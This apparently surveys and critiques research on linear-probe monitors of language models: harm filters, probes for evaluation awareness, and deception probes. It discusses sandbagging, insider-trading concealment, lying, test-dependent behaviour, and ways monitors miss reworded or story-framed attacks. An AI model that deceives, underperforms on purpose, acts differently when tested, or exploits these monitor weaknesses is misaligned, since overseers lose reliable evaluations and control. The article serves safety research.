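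A sentence-embedding model is a separate, usually small model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. A linear classifier can use that vector just as a probe uses an activation. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared such classifiers with probes on 15 models and tested them on reworded and disguised prompts. Linear probes on activations from the end of the user's request did about as well as sentence-embedding classifiers trained on the same examples. Latent Guard, an existing monitor that averages over all of a model's layers, ranked prompts by harmfulness less accurately than word counts did in every model.

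### Reading the decision to refuse

Mishra and colleagues also found a monitor reading that depends on the particular model. The chat format adds a few fixed tokens between the user's request and the reply. Monitors that read the last of these tokens caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same rate of false alarms. The models might seem to have recognised harm in requests they went on to answer.

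To test this, Mishra and colleagues took prompts that one model refuses and another answers. For each model, they measured the AUROC of its monitor in predicting that model's refusals on those prompts, then added the two values and subtracted 1. If both monitors gave the same scores to the same text, the result would be exactly 0, because every prompt that one model refuses is one the other answers, so the two AUROCs would sum to 1. For comparison, using a model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal as the score gives 0.45 to 0.49.

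The monitor's reading at the end of the request was largely shared across models, as a judgment of the text would be. The reading just before the reply followed each model's own decision, so it reflects the model's inclination to refuse rather than a separate recognition of harm. A persuasive framing that makes the model more willing to answer also lowers the monitor's score. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases and missed those worded differently, so some of the extra detections were requests the model had in fact refused.

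### Filters in production

Kramár and colleagues present Google DeepMind's Gemini probes as a filter for cyberattack requests and make no claim about the model's mind, so showing that a text classifier could do the same job would not refute them. Word counts are still a useful comparison because they also take little compute, and a company should know whether the probes catch more of these requests than word counts do.

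Failures on new data matter as much for a filter as for a claim about cognition. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple linear probe, averaging over all tokens, missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, while the design they selected missed 3%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the selected design missed 42%, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same prompts.

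To reduce false alarms on legitimate requests, Kramár and colleagues added harmless security questions that look like attacks to the training data, such as a request to explain how a well-known breach worked. Schwarz's results with matched pairs suggest that such examples help. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled new questions of this kind for testing. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1%.

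The same probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 7,000 false alarms in a million requests. One remedy is to use the probe only for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error estimates are uncertain.

The finding about refusals also applies to filters, which companies run partly to catch harmful requests that the model would answer. A probe that mainly tracks the model's inclination to refuse will tend to miss those requests, even if its overall accuracy is high.

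## Probes for whether a model knows it is being tested

Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, have the same weakness as probes for harmful requests, in that researchers usually take the two classes of prompts the probe must distinguish from different collections. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised them, so AI companies now track this ability in their models. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested suggests a test. A probe avoids this problem by reading the model's activations while it processes an ordinary prompt.

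### Separating test prompts from real ones

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta. They built the probe that transferred best from 203 direct questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". They filled in each answer in turn and recorded the model's activation at the answer. The probe's direction is the average activation for one answer minus the average for the other. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of this direction with the activation at each token and averaged the results.

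Nguyen and colleagues tested a probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as tests and half as real use. It had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. It also transferred to several other collections of benchmark questions and user requests. On four sets of deception tests, it classified 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% of the prompts as tests. They concluded that the model internally represents the difference between testing and deployment, and that current safety tests may already look artificial to it.

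However, length and special characters are weak baselines. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, word counts reached 0.993 on the same 400 prompts. Most of the test prompts are multiple-choice questions, identifiable by words like "choices", while the real requests more often contain "write" and "me". The paper notes that the comparison is unfair because the word-count classifier was trained on labels from this dataset and the probe was not. Still, the word-count result means that a direction related to format could score well without representing anything about tests. The probe's mistakes fit this explanation, since it classified some real users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

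The choice of layer may also have raised the score. Nguyen and colleagues picked the best layer using the same SAD prompts, but tried the random directions only at that layer. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* measures how much such a choice can contribute by taking a similar set of questions and randomly swapping which answer counts as "test" before averaging, which makes the resulting direction meaningless. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the published direction scored the equivalent of 0.69 at its best layer, while the meaningless ones averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt layout. Llama's 0.816 is higher, but the paper does not include this control for Llama 70B.

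Researchers still build probes from SAD. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) balances the order of the answer options so that a probe cannot rely on the answer's letter alone, but the test prompts still differ in format from the real ones.

Evidence about evaluation awareness can support three claims of increasing strength:

- The prompt looks like a test, so a competent reader could recognise it from the text.
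- The model represents the prompt as a test, and not just as, say, a multiple-choice question.
- The model acts on that representation, for example by refusing more requests.

Nguyen and colleagues' classification results support only the claim that the prompts look like tests. To look for an effect on behaviour, they told the model that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent and that it should get questions about hazardous knowledge wrong. This lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence saying that the model was now deployed recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model does not use this representation when it underperforms on purpose. The added sentence also told the model not to worry about being shut down, so it may have worked by removing the reason for the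 original instruction.

### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such probes respond to the context of a prompt or only to its format. The study uses four groups of prompts, so that each format occurs in both contexts:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
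| Casual format | First lines of MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT requests |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are standard benchmarks of general knowledge, science and maths. ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and MuTual is a dataset that tests reasoning about dialogue. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or maths problems.

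The median benchmark question was 248 characters long, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT requests. To remove this difference, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and sampled the same number of requests from each range, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. Devbunova also removed answers that DeepSeek had accidentally included in its rewrites.

The probes read the activation at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user requests, the contrast earlier studies used. The paired probe was trained on all four groups. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each layer-24 probe classified as tests.

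| Probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe classified text by its format in all four groups. Before Devbunova removed the leaked answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, which partly hid this pattern. Formal language alone had almost no effect, since the probe classified about 0% of the requests as tests when DeepSeek rewrote them in an academic tone but left them as free-form text. The results were similar at every layer reported.

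This is strong evidence that a probe trained on the usual contrast can detect benchmark format and nothing else. It is not evidence, as Devbunova also says, that the model fails to recognise tests. A person shown a four-option multiple-choice question might reasonably take it for a test, even if it began as a user's request. The 94.5% is an error only if prompts are judged by where they came from rather than by what they look like.

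### Why training on all four groups changes the probe

Suppose an activation has just two entries. The first is 3 for benchmark format and −3 for casual format. The second is 1 for a test and −1 for real use, so format is the larger signal.

The standard probe is trained only on test prompts with the activation (3, 1) and real requests with the activation (−3, −1). Training moves the weights w towards the test activations and away from the real-request activations, so both kinds of prompt push w in the direction (3, 1). With w = (3, 1), a real request in benchmark format, (3, −1), scores 9 − 1 = 8, and the probe classifies it as a test. A casual test prompt, (−3, 1), scores −8, and the probe classifies it as real use. Training doesn't penalise these errors because format and context always agree in the training data.

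Now suppose the probe trains on equal numbers from all four groups. Starting from zero weights, it gives every prompt a probability of 0.5, so the first step is proportional to:

(3, 1) + (−3, 1) − (3, −1) − (−3, −1) = (0, 4)

The format entries cancel because benchmark format is as common among real requests as among tests, while the context entries add up. By symmetry, the same happens at every later step, so the probe ends up using only context, even though format is the larger signal.

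Crossing a confound with the label in this way makes the confound useless for predicting the label, but the probe can still learn to use any other feature that correlates with the label. For example, if the activation had a third entry that was −1 for text derived from ShareGPT and 1 for everything else, the paired probe would learn to use it, since it matches the label in all four groups.

### What the paired probe may have learned

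All the real-use prompts came from ShareGPT, and none of the test prompts did. The paired probe could therefore succeed by recognising typical ShareGPT topics and any peculiarities of DeepSeek's rewrites. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four groups it was trained on, whereas the standard probe had not been trained on two of them. The paired probe's better results show that the activations differ between these sources, but not that the probe would recognise a test from a new source.

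The perfect score on casual test prompts is the most suspicious result. These prompts are the first lines of MuTual dialogues, which Devbunova calls a proxy for conversational evaluation. Without the rest of the dialogue or a question about it, a reader or a model would find little in such a line to show that it belongs to a test. A probe that classifies all of them correctly has probably learned the surface features of MuTual lines. The lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard probe's two training groups.

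Another of Devbunova's results supports this suspicion. The paired probe classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are well-known safety benchmarks. A probe that had learned a general concept of testing might miss some of these prompts, because they read like user requests, but it should not rate every MuTual line as more test-like than all of them.

A better test would include several sources in each of the four groups, with some used for training and others held out. A text classifier trained on the same groups would also be a useful baseline.

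The study covers only one model, which has 8 billion parameters, and larger models may rely less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models with about 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recalling a benchmark or inferring the purpose of the prompt. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may differ from the computation behind its answer.

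### Recognition that fails when the format changes

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models and used Devbunova's four groups to test the models' own judgments. On ordinary transcripts, the best model distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score was 0.622, and several of the stronger models fell to about chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Devbunova probed, fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

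The paired probe separates test prompts from real ones almost perfectly, but the same model cannot tell them apart when asked. This makes the probe's success harder to interpret as evaluation awareness. The two results are compatible, since a model may fail to report something that its activations encode, but a simpler explanation would be that the probe detects which source each prompt came from.

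Nayan and colleagues take a more favourable view of the internal signal, partly because of an experiment in which they trained a logistic-regression probe on SAD prompts and tested it on held-out prompts with changes that confused the model. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.983 or above. They conclude that the changes disrupted the model's answer but not its representation of the context.

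The changes were too limited to show this. One added a request for JSON output to the end of every prompt, and the other two added an introduction stating that the AI was being tested. All three kept the original wording, so any vocabulary that had distinguished the two classes was still there. The model's lower accuracy is also a questionable sign of failure. With the shorter introduction, it labelled more prompts of both kinds as tests, which is a sensible response to being told that it is being tested. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the class averages, scored near chance on the same prompts.

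Their results on Devbunova's prompts are more informative, because the probes were trained on direct questions about testing and so could not learn to recognize the four sources. For ten Gemma models, the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.631 to 0.752. This is some evidence of a signal that persists across the change of format, but picking the best of up to 48 layers inflates these scores, and the average over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60.

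Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Models whose activations separated the SAD prompts well were no better at recognising test transcripts when asked (ρ = −0.11). A high probe score therefore poorly predicts whether a model will say it recognises a test.

### Labels from the model itself

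To check whether a model represents a prompt as a test, researchers need a label for whether the model recognised it as one. The prompt's source can't provide that label, because a student may paste a benchmark-style question into a chatbot, and a tester may copy a real user's request.

One way to check such a probe is to compare it with what the model writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from pairs of phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six models, the direction separated real requests from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it barely predicted which benchmark prompts would lead the model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the models it was no higher than for random directions. This is weak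 evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of the responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

To create a better label, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to reveal when it recognizes a test. They first trained it on fictional documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the symbol but stop discussing tests in its chain of thought. When told in the system prompt that the conversation was an evaluation, the model added the symbol to 94.3% of HarmBench answers, up from 5.0%. When told that it was not an evaluation, the model added the symbol to less than 1% of answers on every dataset tested, including multiple-choice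 benchmarks where the share had been close to 100%. The symbol therefore depends on more than format, although without either statement the model used it mainly for typical test questions.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the symbol with ten probes built on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. Just before the model began reasoning, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. The four probes built from contrasting descriptions of the situation had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these four scored 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark, but every prompt in that benchmark begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The same probe scored 0.477 on real user requests. Two tools that describe activations in words were also unreliable.

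These results are the most direct evidence on whether probes detect that a model represents a prompt as a test, and they are mostly negative. The information may still be in the activations, since a probe trained on the symbol itself might find it. The further training may also have changed how the model represents tests, which would make probes from the original model work less well.

### Steering and behaviour

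The direction that scored 0.477 on user requests worked much better for steering. Adding it raised the share of those requests that received the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered the share to 0.9%. A direction can influence a behaviour without predicting when the behaviour will occur naturally, so successful steering does not show that a monitor reading the same direction will work.

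Some evidence suggests that steering also affects safety. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) trained probes on reasoning passages in which three models considered whether the user was testing them. The probes were 93% to 95% accurate, but a text classifier might do as well, because the passages often mention testing explicitly. Abdelnabi and Salem then edited the models' weights along the probe's direction. QwQ-32B showed evaluation awareness in 17.7% of its responses to harmful prompts before the edit, 57.9% after it, and 0.8% after an edit in the opposite direction.

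Increasing test awareness made the models carry out more of the harmful tasks that were clearly hypothetical. On tasks with realistic details, the effect differed between models, and in Qwen3, reducing awareness doubled the number of harmful tasks carried out. Abdelnabi and Salem show that the direction can affect behaviour, but the edits also changed the models' written reasoning, which may have influenced their decisions. The experiment does not establish that an unedited model complies or refuses because it has recognised a test.

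Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once and compared the results with steering in random directions, which helps rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while steering in a random direction lowered it by 2.5 points. This supports the claim that the "evaluation" direction affects behaviour, although the result comes from 200 prompts and one model.

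Their other results are less clear. Steering towards "evaluation" lowered the model's AUROC at recognising test transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction gave 0.685. But steering towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.601, and the random direction lowered it almost as much, to 0.608. The "deployment" figures contradict the paper's claim that random directions reproduced none of the effects.

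## Probes for deceptive answers compared with a language model reading the transcript

Reading a model's activations could plausibly detect deception better than reading its text, since the text alone often doesn't show whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake. The best-known attempt to detect deception from activations is the Apollo probe, named after Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

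### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on simple statements of fact. The model processed each statement twice, once after being instructed to pretend to be an honest person and once after being instructed to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to predict which instruction the model had received. The researchers supplied the statement, so it was identical in both cases. They also left out the last few tokens, stopping, for example, at "The blue whale is the". Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true.

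A text classifier that saw only these statements would score 0.5. But the activations also carry information from the instruction, and a classifier that read the instruction could get every label right by looking for the word "deceptive". The probe may have learned to detect an intention to deceive, or only a mention of deception in the context.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote itself. In one scenario, the model conceals insider trading, and in another, it deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). In a third, it is asked to play a character with a reason to lie, although it is disputed whether role-played lies count as lies. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. They call such probes promising but not yet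 a robust defence.

Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), points out that the probe responded far less to ordinary chat, so it may partly detect text about deception, whether or not that text is deceptive. The probe also flagged some honest confessions of earlier deception, which fits this explanation. The 1% false-alarm rate may therefore be too optimistic for the cases that matter most, such as honest answers to questions about a suspicious trade, which have much more to do with deception than ordinary chat does.

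Another version of the probe, trained on role-playing scenarios, distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones well, but not from ordinary chat. A different version read the activations after the researchers had added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", and it distinguished deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

### A corrected threshold

For the paper *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the Apollo probe and could reproduce its catch rate only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens. The threshold is meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses, so 1% of their average scores should exceed it. The code instead set the threshold so that 1% of the individual token scores from those responses exceeded it. Correcting this lowered the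 share of deceptive responses caught in the role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

Differences in length could produce an error in this direction. Suppose 98 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0. Two more ordinary responses have five tokens each. Every token scores 1 in one of them and 2 in the other. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score above 0, so the pooled method sets the threshold at 0, and the probe flags both short responses. That is 2% of responses, twice the intended rate. Flagging only one of them requires raising the threshold to 1, and the probe then misses any deceptive response that scores between 0 and 1.

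The correction doesn't affect the AUROC. The probe still ranks responses well, but it misses more than a quarter of the role-played lies at the intended false alarm rate.

### GPT-4o reading the same transcript

As a text baseline, Apollo Research gave GPT-4o the transcripts and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. The team reports that its best probes did about as well as GPT-4o, and acknowledges that it spent more effort on improving the probes than on improving the baseline.

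The comparison suggests that a good reader could detect most of the deception from the transcripts. The probe's high AUROC is therefore no evidence that it detected anything the text didn't show, though it may have. If the probe and GPT-4o each missed a different 5% of the lies, using both could catch them all. If they missed the same lies, the probe's only advantage would be that it takes less compute.

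In an online discussion of the result, one critic argued that many people had hoped probes would reveal thinking that a model's written reasoning doesn't show, and that probes which struggle to beat GPT-4o don't do this. The critic later added that a probe might detect hidden information and still do no better than a text reader because of other weaknesses. Another commenter called 96% to 99% a great start. Both have a point, since a probe that matches GPT-4o is good enough to use as a filter that needs little compute, but its score doesn't show that it reads the model's cognition. Apollo Research itself called for tests in which the transcript doesn't make the deception obvious.

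*Did you lie?* includes a test that is harder for a text reader. A system prompt leads a model to give wrong answers to trivia questions it can answer correctly. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript, including any chain of thought, but not the system prompt. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | Apollo probe | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.53 |
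| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The first three models don't write a chain of thought, so the judge has little evidence of whether a wrong answer is a lie or a mistake. The probe did better than the judge on these three models and on Gemma 3 12B, while the judge did better on all the others.

The probe's advantage on those four models may come only from traces of the system prompt, which the judge never saw. Showing the judge that prompt would make its task trivial. The judge also had to score a response at least 8 out of 10 for it to count as a lie. With a threshold that strict, the judge's balanced accuracy may understate how well it ranked the responses.

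Language models reading the transcript can also do well on lies that no one explicitly requested. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open models in 12 settings, most of which put some pressure on the model to contradict what it had said when asked neutrally. Given simple prompts, Qwen3-235B detected lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the prompt and type of lie.

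Models detected lies better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. If models could easily report their own intentions, asking about their own lies should have worked at least as well. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that models may avoid breaking character when asked about themselves, so the result doesn't rule out knowledge of their own intentions.

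A probe can also look like a lie detector when it detects only whether a statement is true. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Probes on the smallest models performed at chance, while those on larger reasoning models were over 90% accurate. Larger models are more likely to know the right answer, so probes that detected only whether the argument's conclusion was true could show the same trend. A language model reading the transcript could judge that too if it knew the answer. GPT-4o was about ten percentage points more accurate at judging these arguments than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

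### New styles and new datasets

A probe that has learned a general sign of deception should keep working when the style or setting changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the researchers changed the style of the text in eight ways. Probes trained on varied styles averaged an AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in their training data.

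The recovery shows that the original training data was too narrow. Varied examples made style a less reliable guide to the label, so the probes had to use something else, which could still be a feature of the text, such as its meaning. A text classifier trained on the same examples might recover as well. Removing information about how uncertain the model was about its next token changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes were not only measuring that uncertainty.

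Changes of dataset are harder to overcome. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with Apollo's original instructions on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 when the system prompt told the model to lie about its own character, but 0.518 on sandbagging. On questions about known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, it scored 0.374, which means it ranked the answers worse than guessing would. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, but an operator would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them.

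An independent researcher's online replication found stronger reversals. The researcher ran the Llama 70B transcripts through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained new probes on those models' activations. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.468 on other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored only 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually rated deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. The role-playing responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format may have affected the scores.

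The smaller models had only read Llama's lies, so their activations could reflect Llama's intention to deceive only as far as the text revealed it. Yet on sandbagging, probes on all five models scored 0.99 to 1.00 when trained and tested on the same dataset. A similar score from a probe on Llama would therefore not show that the probe had detected anything specific to Llama.

Natarajan and colleagues also tried to find better training instructions. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the facts. The claim that the probes don't capture the facts' content is well supported, but the result doesn't establish that they capture intent, because a probe that detected traces of the instructions' wording would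 also depend heavily on the instructions.

The best single pair of instructions raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797 and the AUROC on MASK's known facts to 0.697. The last two figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the pairs using the test results. For *Did you lie?*, the Institute's researchers retrained the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instructions, and its median balanced accuracy on the trivia lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

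They also tested the original probe on Qwen 3.5 27B with a system prompt that told the model the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing it. The probe's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.91 on the trivia lies. A different probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.90 to 0.93, so what a probe learns depends a good deal on where it reads the activations.

A probe that fails on a new dataset often works once it is trained on that dataset. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on other data scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the corresponding dataset scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though they could use only 100 dimensions of the activations. The paper concludes that the activations contain the information needed to detect deception, but that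 the original probe learned a direction that does not generalise. That may be right, but a probe trained on the new dataset could also score well by using surface features that happen to distinguish lies from honest answers in that dataset.

Hopkins and colleagues found the same poor transfer between types of lie without using probes. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify whether a transcript contained a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Detectors transferred best between lies that looked similar, such as claiming to be unable to make text-based drawings and playing chess badly on purpose. Some of the poor transfer may come from the labels, about a quarter of which changed when GPT-5 checked them.

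### What activations add to the text

Comparing a probe with a text reader doesn't show how much the two could achieve together. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measure this with what they call the black-to-white performance boost:

boost = performance with text and probe − performance with text alone

A boost of zero means the probe adds nothing useful to what the text monitor already detects, however well the probe performs alone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) summarises earlier work as finding that deception probes weakly outperform methods without access to the model's internals. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Parrack and colleagues also found that the probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

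The opposite approach is to remove evidence from the text and measure how much worse the probe performs. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did this for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias, by filtering out revealing text such as system prompts or written reasoning. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Much of their performance therefore depended on evidence that a text monitor could also use.

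Goyal and colleagues measured how much each additional kind of access to a model improved a classifier for detecting deception. They used four models' replies to questions about whether a statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". Some system prompts told the model to deceive the user. The first classifier used only the user's question and the reply. The researchers then added a summary of the log-probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its reply, then activations from a layer near the output, and finally activations from five more layers. The table gives each classifier's AUROC after training on 3,000 transcripts.

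| Model | Text | + log-probabilities | + one layer | + all six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

On average, log-probabilities added 0.041, the first layer 0.077 and the other five layers together 0.012. With only 100 training transcripts, the first layer added much more, raising the average from 0.727 to 0.924. That is higher than the 0.904 the classifier reached with 3,000 transcripts but no activations.

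These gains overstate what activations would add to a competent reader. The text classifier received only the text's length and its token frequencies, compressed into 128 numbers, so it had no word order and almost no knowledge of the world. The study used only statements that the model normally judged correctly, and the lies were wrong answers to them. A reader who knows that Bishkek is a city can therefore recognise the lie when a model denies it. A capable language model might do about as well as the classifier with activations, in which case activations would add almost nothing.

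The activations and log-probabilities also came from runs that included the instruction to deceive, which the text classifier never saw. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned partly from traces of that instruction.

They also applied the trained classifiers to lies the model told without a system prompt instructing it to. Here, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge. In one version, the model lies by choosing a different answer from the one it gives in a neutral setting, and in the other, by denying that it knows the answer.

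| Type of lie | Model | Text | Text, log-probabilities and all six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answer | Llama 70B | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Different answer | Mistral 24B | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Different answer | Qwen 72B | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Denied knowledge | Llama 70B | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Denied knowledge | Mistral 24B | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| Denied knowledge | Qwen 72B | 0.628 | 0.870 |

Access to the model's internals helped in every row, by 0.016 to 0.273. This is better evidence that activations add something, because the models weren't told to lie, so the activations couldn't carry traces of that instruction. But the results vary widely, and for Llama the classifier with full access stayed close to chance. On the first type of lie, the classifiers for Llama and Mistral did better with log-probabilities alone, at 0.570 and 0.558, than with activations added. Across all the new types of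 lie, the average AUROC with full access fell from 0.695 with 100 training transcripts to 0.668 with 3,000.

The most revealing test uses only replies in which the model says it doesn't know the answer. Such a reply counts as a lie if the model gave the answer in a neutral setting and as honest otherwise, so its wording does little to show which it is. With full access, the AUROC was 0.623 for Llama, 0.689 for Mistral and 0.624 for Qwen, so the classifiers detected a weak difference between false and honest denials. That difference might not come from the act of lying, because a classifier could beat chance just by estimating whether the model knows the answer.

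## Probes that predict whether the model will answer correctly

Some researchers train probes to estimate, before a model answers a question, whether it knows the answer. They label each question by whether the model answers it correctly, which depends partly on what that model knows.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, make the clearest case that activations reveal this knowledge. They gave trivia questions to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the activation at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. Their probe's direction is the average activation for questions the model answered correctly, minus the average for questions it got wrong. They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals.

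For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on the same labels using question embeddings from an OpenAI model, and asked each model how confident it was. On TriviaQA, an embedding classifier did slightly better than the probe. On the new datasets, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of the best alternative by 0.05 to 0.18 for cities, 0.10 to 0.22 for birth years and 0.04 to 0.15 for medals. No method worked well on the maths problems in GSM8K. They conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence beyond what the question's meaning provides.

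The probe may instead be detecting how hard the question is. One test question asks which country Hungerford is in. Hungerford is a small English town, so most models and most people will find this harder than the same question about London. A language model trained on much of the internet may represent the town as obscure, and a probe could use that to predict failure whether or not this particular model knows the answer. Obscurity also makes questions about birth years and medals harder, so a probe that transfers well between datasets could still be relying on it.

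### Human difficulty and model difficulty

In competition maths, students' results show how hard each question is for people, which can then be separated from how hard it is for a model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict both human difficulty and the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. They report rank correlations, where 1 means the probe ordered the questions correctly and 0 means its order was unrelated to the correct one. The probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Predictions from word counts reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate.

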